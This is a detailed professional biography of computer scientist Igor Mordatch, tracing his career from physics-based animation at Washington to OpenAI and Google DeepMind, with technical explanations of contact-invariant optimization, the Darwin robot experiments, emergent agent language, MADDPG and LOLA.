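# Igor Mordatch: a professional biography, from physics-based animation to OpenAI and Google DeepMind

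## Career, posts and collaborators

Igor Mordatch is a computer scientist who studies how simulated characters, robots and, more recently, language models can work out for themselves how to reach a goal. He began in computer graphics. His best-known doctoral work, at the University of Washington, is contact-invariant optimization, a method that simultaneously finds a movement and the points where the body touches the world. At OpenAI he worked on groups of agents that learn together. Some developed a simple language, and others learned to use boxes and ramps as tools in a game of hide-and-seek. At Google he was the last-named author, usually the senior one, on papers about Decision Transformer, which chooses actions by predicting the next item in a sequence, and multiagent debate, in which copies of a language model read one another's answers and revise their own.

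The posts are easy to list and in places hard to date.

| Period | Post | Main theme |
|---|---|---|
| Before the PhD | University of Toronto, first degree | 3D navigation tools |
| Until 2015 | University of Washington, PhD | Synthesis of movement |
| Undated, probably by 2013 | Visiting researcher, Stanford and Pixar Research | Animation |
| 2015–2016 | University of California, Berkeley, postdoc | Humanoid robots |
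| 2016 to at least 2018 | OpenAI | Groups of learning agents |
| Start between 2018 and 2021 | Google Brain, later Google DeepMind | Sequence models, robotics, language models |

### Toronto and the first papers

Mordatch earned his first degree, in computer science and mathematics, at the University of Toronto, according to a biography that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences published for a talk he gave there in March 2016. The biography doesn't include a graduation date. His earliest publication listed on dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a 2007 poster on interfaces for 3D animation, which he wrote with Patrick Coleman, Karan Singh and Ravin Balakrishnan.

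Mordatch then co-wrote three papers with Azam Khan and others, in 2008 and 2009, on moving around in 3D scenes. One introduced ViewCube (2008), a small cube in the corner of a 3D scene that turns with the scene to show which way the camera is facing. Users can click or drag the cube to turn the camera. Autodesk built it into its design software, where it became a standard feature. Mordatch's later biographies mention no job at Autodesk, and it is unclear in what capacity he worked on the project.

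In 2010 Mordatch turned from interface design to moving bodies, with two papers written with Martin de Lasa and Aaron Hertzmann on simulated figures that walk under the laws of physics. Unlike a figure whose walk is drawn by an animator, a physically simulated figure has to produce its walk by applying forces at its joints, and it falls over if the forces are wrong. Most of Mordatch's work over the next six years addressed this problem.

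### The Washington PhD

Mordatch completed his PhD at the University of Washington in 2015. The MIT biography lists two supervisors, Emanuel Todorov and Zoran Popović, while the university library's dissertation record lists only Todorov. Todorov led the Movement Control Laboratory, where Mordatch worked (UW CSE, 2015), and Popović directed the Center for Game Science. Todorov was probably the formal advisor, with Popović a second supervisor in practice; the three were publishing together by 2012.

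In his dissertation, *Automated Discovery and Learning of Complex Movement Behaviors*, Mordatch (2016) aimed to have a simulated body discover its movements from a few core principles, without an engineer designing each one by hand and without recordings of people to copy. He submitted the dissertation in 2015, and the library released it in 2016. He pursued this aim in two ways, by computing finished movements and by training controllers that a user can steer as they run, and he kept returning to both in the rest of his career.

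Trajectory optimization computes a whole movement at once, by searching for the path that best meets a set of costs. Let xₜ be the position and speed of every body part at time t, and uₜ the forces that the joints apply. The search looks for the sequence of states x₁, …, xₙ and forces u₁, …, uₙ with the smallest total cost

c(x₁, u₁) + c(x₂, u₂) + … + c(xₙ, uₙ),

subject to the laws of motion, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). The cost c might charge for effort and for ending up far from a target. Nobody has to specify how the figure should get there, which is the attraction. The drawback is that the answer fits one movement from one starting point. Give the figure a hard push halfway through and the plan no longer applies.

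A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Given the observation oₜ at time t, the policy π outputs the action uₜ = π(oₜ). Because it outputs an action for any observation, a policy can respond to the push without a new search, though the response isn't guaranteed to be good. Most of the computation happens before the policy is used. Mordatch noted in his dissertation that discovery and learning relied on cloud computing and graphics processors, whereas the finished controllers could drive an interactive animation in real time on any hardware.

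Mordatch also visited Stanford and Pixar Research, the film studio's research group, in or around these years, though the MIT biography does not date either visit. The visits probably led to two papers in 2013. He wrote one, on animating human legs, with Vladlen Koltun, then at Stanford, and the other, on imitating an artist's style in animation, with Michael Kass and others from Pixar. The second paper does not involve physics and is the last in the dblp list that is purely about computer graphics.

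### Berkeley, OpenAI and the Carnegie Mellon post

By November 2015 Mordatch had moved to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral researcher with Pieter Abbeel, a specialist in robot learning. Earlier that year, he, Abbeel and two colleagues had published a paper on robots grasping objects in clutter. UW CSE described him as lead researcher on a project with Darwin, a small humanoid robot that planned movements in simulation before adjusting them to the real world. *MIT Technology Review* published two articles about the project within about a month. According to the magazine's summary of the method, which UW CSE repeated in December, Mordatch gave a robot an end goal and an algorithm worked out how to achieve it.

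He was also looking for a faculty job. His March 2016 talk at MIT was a candidate's seminar, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences announced under the heading of a faculty search in "Cognitive Processes". The talk covered his dissertation, and its abstract presented the research as robotics, as animation and as a way to study human movement. That breadth helps to explain why someone with a computer graphics record spoke in a department of brain science.

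In August 2016 OpenAI, then less than a year old, published an update on its staff. The new permanent members included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic. Mordatch was one of five people who would work there for "a more limited period of time"; his entry explained that he would join the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in September 2017. OpenAI listed his interests as optimal control and machine learning, with applications in robotics, biomechanics and neuroscience. Amodei's entry mentioned a paper on AI safety, but neither Mordatch's entry nor the MIT biography mentioned the subject, and his co-authored papers don't establish his personal views on it.

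There is no clear sign that Mordatch ever took up the Carnegie Mellon post, and there is some good evidence that he did not, at least on the announced date. The stronger evidence is his job title in 2018, which was senior researcher at OpenAI. In October 2017, a month after he was due in Pittsburgh, he also released a study of agents that learn by competing with one another. His four co-authors included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. The study is weaker evidence because a new professor could have kept writing with former colleagues, and papers often appear months after the work. The reason the plan changed is not public.

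The move to OpenAI brought a change of method as well as of employer. Reinforcement learning is the training of a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. The agent acts, the environment returns a number for each step, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions which led to higher totals become more likely. Formally, it seeks the policy π that maximizes the expected value of

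r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

where rₜ is the reward at step t. In its basic form the procedure does not need the equations of motion f that trajectory optimization relies on. It only needs an environment in which the agent can try things, very many times. This matters once there are several agents, because the world that each one faces then includes the others, and nobody has an equation for what they will do next while they too are learning.

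Mordatch began posting preprints, papers put online before or without formal review, at the same time. The dblp list has 15 entries from 2007 to 2015, and none is a preprint. The first two preprints on the list date from October 2016, two months after the staff update. One was about language learning, and the other, which Mordatch wrote with a group that included Paul Christiano and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, was about transferring skills from simulation to real robots.

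### Google Brain and Google DeepMind

Mordatch next joined Google Brain, the deep-learning group in Google's research division, but the date of the move is uncertain. He was at OpenAI in 2018, and the hide-and-seek paper he wrote with six OpenAI researchers, published in September 2019, came out of his time there. By June 2021 he was a co-author of Brax, a physics simulator from Google. He therefore probably moved between 2018 and June 2021, though co-authorship is weak evidence of employment. In July 2021, for instance, he co-authored a paper on Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for groups of agents, when DeepMind was still a separate laboratory.

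Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and let it run under its own management alongside Google Brain. In April 2023 Google combined the two as Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. As far as the evidence goes, Mordatch's time at Google Brain and Google DeepMind was one continuous stretch of employment, and the change of name does not mark a change in his research.

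Mordatch's Google years are the most productive in his dblp list, with 22 entries for 2022 and 20 for 2023. His work was also at its most varied. Besides sequences and language, it covered robot systems, neural networks that learn how to train other networks, models that propose new crystalline materials and, in one study, how to move single silicon atoms in graphene with an electron microscope. In 2022 he was one of seven organizers of *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that other people then adapt to particular tasks. Much of what he published in this period concerns how to make such networks act as well as describe.

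It is uncertain how much of this work is Mordatch's. RT-1 and RT-2, two of Google's best-known robot systems, each have about fifty authors, and the Open X-Embodiment project, which pooled robot data from many laboratories, has far more. His name in the middle of such a list shows little more than that he took part. Author order is more informative on the smaller papers, where the people who did most of the hands-on work customarily come first and the senior researcher who guided it comes last. Mordatch became mainly a supervisor of other people's projects. He is the last of several authors on 23 of the 50 conference papers that dblp dates to 2017 or later, and he is not the first author of any paper after 2019.

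Mordatch's publications slowed after 2023, to nine entries in 2024 and three in 2025, and the two latest works list him at different institutions. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025), a January study of language models that learn from debates among themselves, gives his affiliation as UC Berkeley. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025), from September, describes robots that first learn from demonstrations and then improve by practicing on their own. It lists Mordatch as the last author, with a Google address.

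The later paper, *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, does not settle the matter. It states in a footnote that the project was completed at Google DeepMind in April 2024, and authors often keep the affiliation they held when they did the work. It is safest to say only that Mordatch was at Google DeepMind in April 2024 and still published under a Google address in September 2025. The Berkeley line may reflect a new post, a visiting arrangement, or an old address from his postdoc.

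### Collaborators

Mordatch's dblp page, as of 28 December 2025, has 135 entries: 60 conference papers, 7 journal articles, 67 preprints and the dissertation. Many works appear twice, as both a preprint and a published paper. Another bibliography, *Igor Mordatch* at CSAuthors, merges most of these pairs and lists at least 91 papers between 2007 and 2025.

Mordatch's most frequent co-author is Abbeel, with 36 shared entries in dblp, or about 22 distinct works. These run from the 2015 grasping paper to a 2024 study of robot imitation, and the collaboration has continued after each of Mordatch's changes of employer. Yilun Du is second, with 27 entries and about 14 works, followed by Shuang Li (18 entries, 9 works) and the Berkeley roboticist Sergey Levine (17 entries, 10 works). Levine's count slightly overstates the connection because it includes several of the very large robotics papers. Todorov,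 who shaped Mordatch's early career more than anyone, has only eight entries, the last from 2019.

Du and Li form the closest-knit group. Du co-wrote all nine of Li's works with Mordatch. Du's first papers with Mordatch date from March 2019, and Li joined them the following year for a paper on energy-based models, which are networks that score each possible answer and search for answers with low scores. The three later worked on debate among language models. Their roles had shifted by the time of *Multiagent Finetuning*, in which Subramaniam and colleagues credited Li, by then at Stanford, and Mordatch with advising the project equally.

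## Movement from first principles: the Washington and Berkeley work

By 2012, hand-built controllers could make simulated people walk well because researchers had included what they knew about walking, such as the order in which the feet land. Little of that knowledge carries over to climbing, or to a creature with four legs. In his dissertation, Mordatch sought a method that needs only a body and a goal. If the user sets a speed for the torso, the method produces a walk, or a run at a higher speed. If the goal is a final position for an object, the method must generate the reaching, grasping and carrying.

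### Why contact is hard

Trajectory optimization usually improves a movement by many small changes, each in the direction that lowers the cost. This works if small changes in the movement make small changes in the cost, but contact breaks that condition. A foot on the ground may carry the whole body, but it gets no support if it is one millimeter higher. If the figure needs to push off with a foot that is still in the air, lowering the foot slightly doesn't change the force, so the search has no slope to follow and stops at a poor solution. Earlier methods mostly avoided the problem by having the user fix the contacts in advance or by staying close to motion capture (recorded human movement).

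Mordatch's first attempt treated each contact as an on/off switch. People could easily set the switches by hand, but searching over them automatically proved practically intractable. Four limbs and ten stages of movement already allow 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion, and each is hard to judge without also working out the detailed movement.

### Contact-invariant optimization

*Discovery of complex behaviors through contact-invariant optimization* (Mordatch, Todorov and Popovic, 2012) replaced the switches with continuous variables. Contact-invariant optimization (CIO) divides a movement into phases, usually 10 to 20 of half a second each, and holds the set of contacts constant within a phase. Every patch of the body that might touch something, such as a sole or a palm, has a number c ≥ 0 for each phase. A large c means the patch should be touching a surface, and a c near zero leaves it free.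 The search adjusts these numbers together with the movement, which gives 1,280 unknowns for a figure with four limbs and 20 phases.

The total cost has four terms:

L = L_CI + L_Physics + L_Task + L_Hint.

The contact term, summed over patches and time steps, is

L_CI = Σ c (‖e‖² + ‖ė‖²),

where e measures the gap and the difference in angle between the patch and the nearest surface, and ė is its rate of change, so that slipping costs something too. On its own this term would drive every c to zero. The physics term stops that from happening. At each time step, CIO calculates the total force τ that the movement requires and then finds the contact forces f and joint forces u that minimize

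‖Jᵀf + Bu − τ‖² + fᵀWf + uᵀRu,

with f kept within the limits of friction. J and B convert the two kinds of force into their effects on the body. The first part is the mismatch between the forces required and the forces supplied, and its sum over time is L_Physics. The other two parts charge for using force. The charge for contact force depends on c, because each patch has the weight

w = 0.01 / (c² + 0.001).

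The penalty weight on force through a patch is 10 when the patch's contact variable c is 0 and about 0.01 when c is 1, a difference of about a thousandfold.

The task term contains the user's goal:

L_Task = Σ ‖h(q_T) − h*‖² + Σ (‖f‖² + ‖u‖² + ‖q̈‖²).

The function h picks out features of the final pose q_T, such as the position of the torso, and h* gives their desired values. The second sum, over time, favors low effort and smooth movement. L_Hint is an optional aid to balance, which Mordatch found useful mainly with two characters.

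A small example shows how c trades off a foot's distance from the ground against its use of force. At one instant, the foot is at height d, and the body needs 1 unit of upward force that only this foot can supply. The example ignores slipping, angles and the task, and its numbers are illustrative except for the constants in w. The force f that minimizes (f − 1)² + wf² is 1/(1 + w), which gives a physics cost of (f − 1)² and a contact cost of cd².

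| Height d | Contact variable c | Force f | Physics cost | Contact cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.8264 | 0 | 0.8264 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.0185 | 0.0625 | 0.0810 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.2500 | 0.2501 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

With the foot in the air, c = 0.25 has the lowest total cost of these choices. The foot then pushes against ground it isn't touching, which is physically impossible but gives the search a slope to follow. If c stays at 0.25, lowering the foot from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the contact cost from 0.0625 to 0.04. The search can keep lowering the foot until it reaches the ground, where a large c adds no contact cost. When the other leg carries the body, this foot needs no force, so c = 0 makes both costs zero at any height and the foot can swing freely.

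CIO solves the problem in three stages, starting from a figure that holds its initial pose. The first stage uses only the task term and quickly finds a movement that reaches the goal, largely ignoring physics. The second stage turns on all the terms, with the physics term at a tenth of its full weight. The third stage raises the physics term to its full weight and drops the hint term. Between stages, CIO adds a little random noise to break symmetries. Computing a complete movement took 2 to 10 minutes on a four-core computer.

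### What the method produced

When the goal was to stand, a figure lying on its back got up differently from one lying on its stomach. When Mordatch added a target position, the figure walked there, although the goal did not describe a pattern of steps. If an obstacle was in the way, the figure stepped over it, propped itself up with its hands or climbed, depending on the obstacle's height. A four-legged figure trotted, moving diagonally opposite legs together. To produce a handstand, Mordatch swapped the hands and feet in the standing goal and required the feet to point upward.

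Cooperation between characters came from the same terms in the objective function. Moving a box requires contact forces, which require a hand on the box, and because arms have a fixed length, someone has to walk over to it. With two characters, one carried the box part of the way and passed it to the other. Penalizing one character's contact forces more heavily shifted more of the carrying to its partner. When one character's target was above its own height, it climbed on top of the other.

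Todorov's laboratory at the University of Washington called CIO "the most powerful dynamic planning method to date". It produced an unusual range of behaviors, but the evidence for the original method was a set of examples, without success rates or a direct comparison with rival methods. The physics model also made movement easier than it is in reality. It put all of a character's mass in the torso, which in effect gave the limbs infinitely strong muscles, so figures sometimes stood with bent knees, held their arms out for no reason or sat down at odd moments. Soles had enough friction to plant on a vertical wall, and hands could pull on a surface as well as push, so climbing was easier than it would be for a person. Mordatch also acknowledged that the user had to choose the possible contact patches and the number of phases in advance. Too few phases could produce physically impossible leaps.

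Two extensions dealt with some of these limits. For hands, where fingertips are curved and objects roll, Mordatch included the contact forces and the points where they act in the main search. Given only the four corners of a square for a pen tip to visit, the simulated hand picked up the pen and drew. It could also twirl a pen, dial a phone and, with a second hand, juggle. However, the model left out the hand's mass, and some finger movements were beyond what human tendons allow.

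The other extension, *Animating Human Lower Limbs Using Contact-Invariant Optimization* (Mordatch, Wang and colleagues, 2013), replaced the simplified body with a full physical model whose legs were driven by simulated muscles and tendons. It also dropped the fixed phases and calculated each contact variable from the force pressing on the foot, so the search could adjust the exact moment of each footfall. This work did include a numerical test, in which the simulated legs, walking at 1.5 meters per second, had an average standard error of 1.37 against recordings of 20 people, compared with 1.53 for an earlier controller designed specifically for walking and running. The improvement is modest, but the new method had no walking-specific controller. Without the muscles, the figure walked in a severe crouch. Under the Moon's gravity, at the same speed, the figure switched to a gait closer to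 running, as people do.

### From single movements to a controller

Each of these movements is a fixed plan, but a game character whose player keeps changing direction needs a policy. Mordatch found that his own method worked better on a walking biped than the obvious approach of computing many good trajectories first and then training a neural network to copy them. That network's error stopped falling early, and when the network controlled the biped, the movement often drifted quickly away from the trajectories the network had learned from.

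There are two reasons for this. A goal usually has many good solutions, and separate searches may choose different ones from nearly the same position. If one plan steps off with the left foot and another with the right, a network that averages them may learn a step that works for neither. Small errors also accumulate, because each action determines the position from which the network chooses the next one. A slightly wrong step soon leads to a position outside the training trajectories.

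Mordatch, Lowrey and colleagues, in *Interactive Control of Diverse Complex Characters with Neural Networks*, a 2015 paper that became a chapter of the dissertation, therefore optimized the trajectories and the network together. For trajectories X¹, …, Xᴺ with task costs Cᵢ, and a policy π with network weights θ, the method minimizes

Σ Cᵢ(Xⁱ) + (α/2) Σ ‖a + Gε − π(s + ε)‖².

Here s is what the character senses, a is the action in the optimized trajectory, and α sets how strongly the network and the trajectory must agree. Training alternates between improving the trajectories with the network held fixed, which favors solutions close to what the network already does, and training the network on the new trajectories. Mordatch compared the optimizer to a good teacher, who adapts to the student and guides in small steps. To deal with the accumulating errors, the random disturbance ε shifts the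 network's sensory input, and the matrix G, which comes from the trajectory optimization, gives the matching correction to the action. The network therefore learns how to return to the planned trajectory as well as how to follow it.

Training took about two and a half hours on a cluster of rented computers, with most of that time spent producing trajectories. The same procedure produced controllers for a swimming turtle-like creature, a bird, three bipeds, and four-legged figures resembling a dog and a spider. A user could move the target while the controllers ran. The simulation still enforced physics only approximately and could apply small forces with no physical source to the body.

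The reviews that NIPS (now NeurIPS) published with the paper were mostly enthusiastic, though one reviewer called the comparisons its weak point. The reviewer suggested that the copying approach might also have benefited from more varied trajectories, which is a fair objection, since the training sets held only 100 to 200 trials of five segments each. The reviewer also asked whether the link between network and trajectories was needed only early in training. The authors replied that, in initial experiments, performance fell when they removed the link late in training. This suggests that the link both helps the search get started and keeps the movements simple enough for the network to reproduce.

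### The Darwin robot

A real robot is a harder test, because its mass, friction and motors never quite match the simulation. Mordatch used Darwin-OP, a small, inexpensive humanoid with 20 motors and a mass of about 2.8 kilograms. When the robot ran a plan optimized for a single model of its body, it often stayed upright but shuffled in place.

Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov, in *Ensemble-CIO*, responded by optimizing over ten slightly different models at once. They varied the mass of each limb, its center of mass and the exact location of the contact points. Each model i has its own movement qᵢ and contact forces fᵢ, but all ten must use nearly the same sequence of target joint angles rᵢ, which are the commands that the motors receive. The quantity to minimize is

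(1/N) Σ [C(qᵢ, fᵢ) + ½‖rᵢ − r̄‖²],

where N = 10, the sum also runs over time, and r̄ is the average command, which goes to the robot. A plan that depends on one exact weight or one exact footfall does badly on some of the models. The resulting gait was more cautious, with flat footfalls, higher foot lifts and a larger number of small steps.

The experiment had three tasks: walking forward, walking sideways and turning 90 degrees. Each task had four conditions, which combined a plan from either one model or the ensemble with either the motors' built-in control alone or an added correction based on measured joint angles and speeds. There were 20 trials of each condition per task, or 240 in total. The ensemble plan with the added correction performed best. The headline success rates were 90% for walking forward, 95% for walking sideways and 80% for turning. If those rates refer to the best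 condition, they represent 18, 19 and 16 successes out of 20.

Success meant only that the robot did not fall, and the experimenters scored progress separately. The samples were small, so with 16 successes in 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The contrast between conditions is more informative than the exact percentages. The added correction helped the ensemble plans but caused more falls with the single-model plans, probably because it relied on the same faulty model as the plan it was correcting. Darwin could also get up from the floor, but its control board failed before the team could count the successes. Planning took about 5 minutes for a walk and up to 20 minutes for getting up, and the robot could not recover from a strong push.

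At Berkeley, Mordatch had the robot correct its model while it moved. Mordatch, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Model-Based Policy Search with Online Model Learning*, split the control into two levels. A network trained in simulation, by the same alternating method, chose the joint positions and speeds for the next moment. A second controller on the robot worked out which motor commands would produce them, using a simple linear model,

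next s = J z,

where z combines the current sensor readings s with the motor command, and J is a table of numbers to learn. After each step the controller compared the prediction with the new reading s′ and adjusted the table:

J ← J + (s′ − Jz) zᵀ / (‖z‖² + α).

A larger α makes the adjustment more gradual. A linear model can't describe a humanoid's movement in general, but this one only had to be right for the next moment, and the update needed little enough computation to run on the robot's own small computer. The robot made small random movements for 30 seconds to produce a starting table. The team also built Darwin's communication delay of 40 to 60 milliseconds into the simulation, because policies trained without it quickly became unstable.

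The physical robot could lean in a direction the user chose and reach for a target with its hand. When the team froze the table after the random movements, the robot fell within three seconds of starting the leaning task. A network that sent commands straight to the motors worked in some situations, but only if the motors' stiffness was carefully tuned, whereas the two-level system worked across a range of stiffness settings. These tasks were less ambitious than the walking in the ensemble experiments. The hardest one, balancing and taking protective steps on a tilting platform, worked only in simulation because it required foot sensors that the robot didn't have.

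## Groups of learning agents at OpenAI

In Mordatch's doctoral work, two simulated figures could pass a box between them because a single search planned both movements. In multi-agent learning, several agents train in one environment with no central planner, and the best behavior for each depends on what the others do. At OpenAI, Mordatch used this setting to look for emergent behavior, which arises from training on a simpler goal without anyone specifying or directly rewarding it.

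### An invented language

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) tested whether agents would develop a language if they needed one to reach their goals. The agents move around a flat simulated world that contains colored landmarks. Each has a private goal that specifies an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a place, and the agent that should perform the action. Often this is another agent, which can't see the goal. At every time step, an agent can move, direct its gaze and broadcast one of up to 20 symbols, which have no meaning at the start.

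All the agents run the same policy π, and training maximizes one shared total,

R(π) = E[Σ r(sᵢᵗ, aᵢᵗ)],

where r is the reward for agent i in state s taking action a at time t, the sum covers all agents and time steps, and E is the average over randomly generated worlds. An agent gains as much from another agent's success as from its own, so it pays both to send useful messages and to act on them.

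Mordatch and Abbeel made the whole simulated world differentiable, so they could calculate how any small change in the network's weights would affect the total reward, rather than relying on trial and error alone. This is close to the trajectory optimization in Mordatch's PhD work, including the smoothing of physical contacts. Symbols raised the same difficulty as footfalls, because an agent utters either one symbol or another, with no gradual change between them.

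Their solution was a recent technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The policy gives each symbol k a probability pₖ. During training, the agent sends a blend of all the symbols, in which symbol k has the weight

Gₖ = exp((log pₖ + εₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + εⱼ)/τ).

Each ε is random noise, calculated as −log(−log u) from a number u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how close the blend comes to a single symbol. If three symbols have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the draws of u are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the message is about 45% the first symbol, 13% the second and 42% the third. A small increase in the third probability slightly changes the blend and therefore what the listener does, so the search has a slope to follow.

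After training, the agents sent single symbols and earned an average physical reward of −0.392, compared with −0.332 for the blended messages used in training. Agents that could not communicate scored −0.920, because the best they could do was move to the middle of all the landmarks.

Mordatch and four co-authors explained in OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017) that the early languages were not the kind the researchers wanted. Some agents repeated a single symbol with pauses between, as in Morse code. The team added a small penalty for each utterance and a preference for finishing quickly, which led the agents to use a wider range of symbols.

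With a large vocabulary, agents also came to use one word for a whole sentence, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". Such a language needs a new word for every combination. Three agents, three actions and three landmarks make 27 possible instructions, but nine reusable words can express them all. A lower limit on the vocabulary didn't help, because training got stuck with several concepts sharing a symbol. Mordatch and Abbeel instead kept the limit of 20 and added a reward for using popular symbols. Each utterance of symbol k earns log p(cₖ), where

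p(cₖ) = nₖ / (α + n − 1).

Here nₖ counts the past uses of that symbol, n counts all utterances, and α is a constant that leaves room for new words. Ignoring α, the penalty is about 0.7 for a symbol that makes up half of all utterances and about 4.6 for one that makes up 1%. The agents could therefore try many symbols early in training and drop the rare ones later.

Other agents invented words for absolute positions, such as "top-most" or "left-most", which worked only in that particular world. The team gave each agent its own randomly rotated view, so that no two agents shared a "top", and the agents switched to naming landmarks by color.

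With these changes, the agents developed separate symbols for actions and landmark colors, and groups of three also developed symbols for the agents themselves. If a world had only one landmark, no word for it formed. In groups of two, the symbol the researchers labeled GOTO usually came first, because the listener could set off toward the middle of the landmarks before hearing which one to visit. In the three-agent language, word order was free and each symbol added its meaning independently, so Mordatch and Abbeel were generous in describing the language as having syntax.

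The language was also less spontaneous than the word "emergence" suggests. Nobody chose the meanings, but the researchers rewarded agents for economy and for correctly predicting one another's goals, and the second reward encouraged informative messages. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) supports this reading. Two agents, each with 64 symbols, scored 100% on combinations they had trained on but only 25.6% on new ones, because they had no need to build messages from reusable parts. A more restricted setting produced a compositional language and raised the score on new combinations to 74.4%.

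Mordatch and Abbeel also switched the symbols off and let the agents see one another. An agent then pointed by gazing at the landmark where its partner should go. When the partner couldn't see gazes, the agent walked to the landmark as a guide, although it received no explicit reward for being there. When the partner could neither see nor hear the agent, the agent pushed it to the target. Mordatch and Abbeel gave examples of these behaviors but no success rates.

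The study was meant to support the wider claim that capturing statistical patterns in text is not enough for agents to interact intelligently with people. OpenAI went further and hypothesized that true understanding would come from agents that learn words together with their effects on the world. Later progress has counted against both claims. Models trained mainly to predict text now hold conversations, write working software and carry out long tasks from plain instructions. The paper's test of understanding, taken from earlier work by Jon Gauthier and Mordatch, was whether an agent can use language to accomplish goals in its environment. By that test, these models understand a great deal. Mordatch's later work on debate among language models starts from models of this kind.

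Some of the argument about grounding, the connection between words and the world, still holds. Most leading models also learn from images and from reinforcement learning on tasks, so their success doesn't isolate what text alone can teach. The extra training connects words with consequences, much as the 2017 paper recommended. A model that learned the word "heavy" from books connects it to weight only indirectly, through people who have lifted things. Whether that counts as the same understanding is a philosophical question that good performance doesn't settle. Imitation also requires an existing language, so it can't explain why languages arise.

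### A critic that sees every agent

OpenAI announced that Mordatch and Ryan Lowe would next connect the invented languages with English. Three months later, they and four others published *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017), which addressed the more basic problem that standard reinforcement learning often failed in the same simulated world. The paper introduced a method called MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. Mordatch was its last author.

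Because the other agents change as they learn, an action that once worked may later fail in the same position. Stored experience goes out of date, and the agent can't tell whether its own action or another agent's caused a bad result. In one task, a speaker knows which landmark is the target and a listener has to go there. If the speaker sends the right symbol but the listener moves the wrong way, the speaker still loses reward. Mordatch and his co-authors explained in OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) that in early trials, listeners often learned to ignore inconsistent speakers. The speakers then had no feedback to help them improve.

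The problem gets worse with more agents. Suppose N agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and receive a reward only if all of them choose 1. A single trial then moves the policies in the right direction with probability 0.5ᴺ, or about one in a thousand for ten agents.

MADDPG is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates the future reward from an action, which gives a steadier training signal than the raw reward. In MADDPG, agent i's policy μᵢ sees only that agent's observation oᵢ, but its critic Qᵢ sees everything:

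aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ), while the critic calculates Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N).

Here x can contain the observations of all the agents, and a₁, …, a_N are all their actions. Once the critic knows every action, the next state no longer depends on the policies that chose them, so the environment is stable again for the purpose of learning. The policy's weights θᵢ move in the direction

E[∇_θᵢ μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇_aᵢ Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)].

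The first factor is how the action changes with the weights, and the second is how the estimated reward changes with the action. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and

y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′),

which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state x′, discounted by γ. Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and the actions a′ come from similar copies of the policies. Each agent has its own critic, so the agents can have opposing rewards. After training, the critics are no longer needed and each agent acts on its own observations. Unlike the language study, this method doesn't require a differentiable model of the world.

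On the speaker and listener task, MADDPG listeners reached the target in 84.0% of episodes after training for 25,000 episodes. The rate was 32.0% for DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, and between 13.6% and 24.8% for four other standard methods. These figures overstate how well the older methods learned the task, because a listener that always goes to the middle of the landmarks sometimes reaches the right one by chance. In a chasing game, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. The advantage was much smaller when agents only had to spread out over landmarks. With six agents, the average distances from the landmarks were almost identical (3.345 and 3.350), although MADDPG agents collided less often.

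The critic's input grows with every added agent, which Lowe and colleagues acknowledged as a drawback. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) still calls MADDPG prominent, while *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes it as no longer widely used. The 2024 introduction adds that other researchers have adopted the centralized critic extensively. That critic is probably the MADDPG paper's most lasting contribution.

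### Opponents that learn

MADDPG takes account of what other agents do but not of how they will learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, with Mordatch last of six authors, addressed this with a method called LOLA. If V¹ and V² are the expected rewards of two agents with weights θ¹ and θ², the first agent improves

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇_θ² V²(θ¹, θ²).

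A LOLA agent considers its reward after the opponent's next learning step, of size η, and chooses weights that steer that step. The test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) 81.0% of the time, against 20.8% for ordinary learners. LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. According to *COLA* (2022), this can make LOLA agents "arrogant", meaning that they try to shape their opponents without adapting to being shaped in return.

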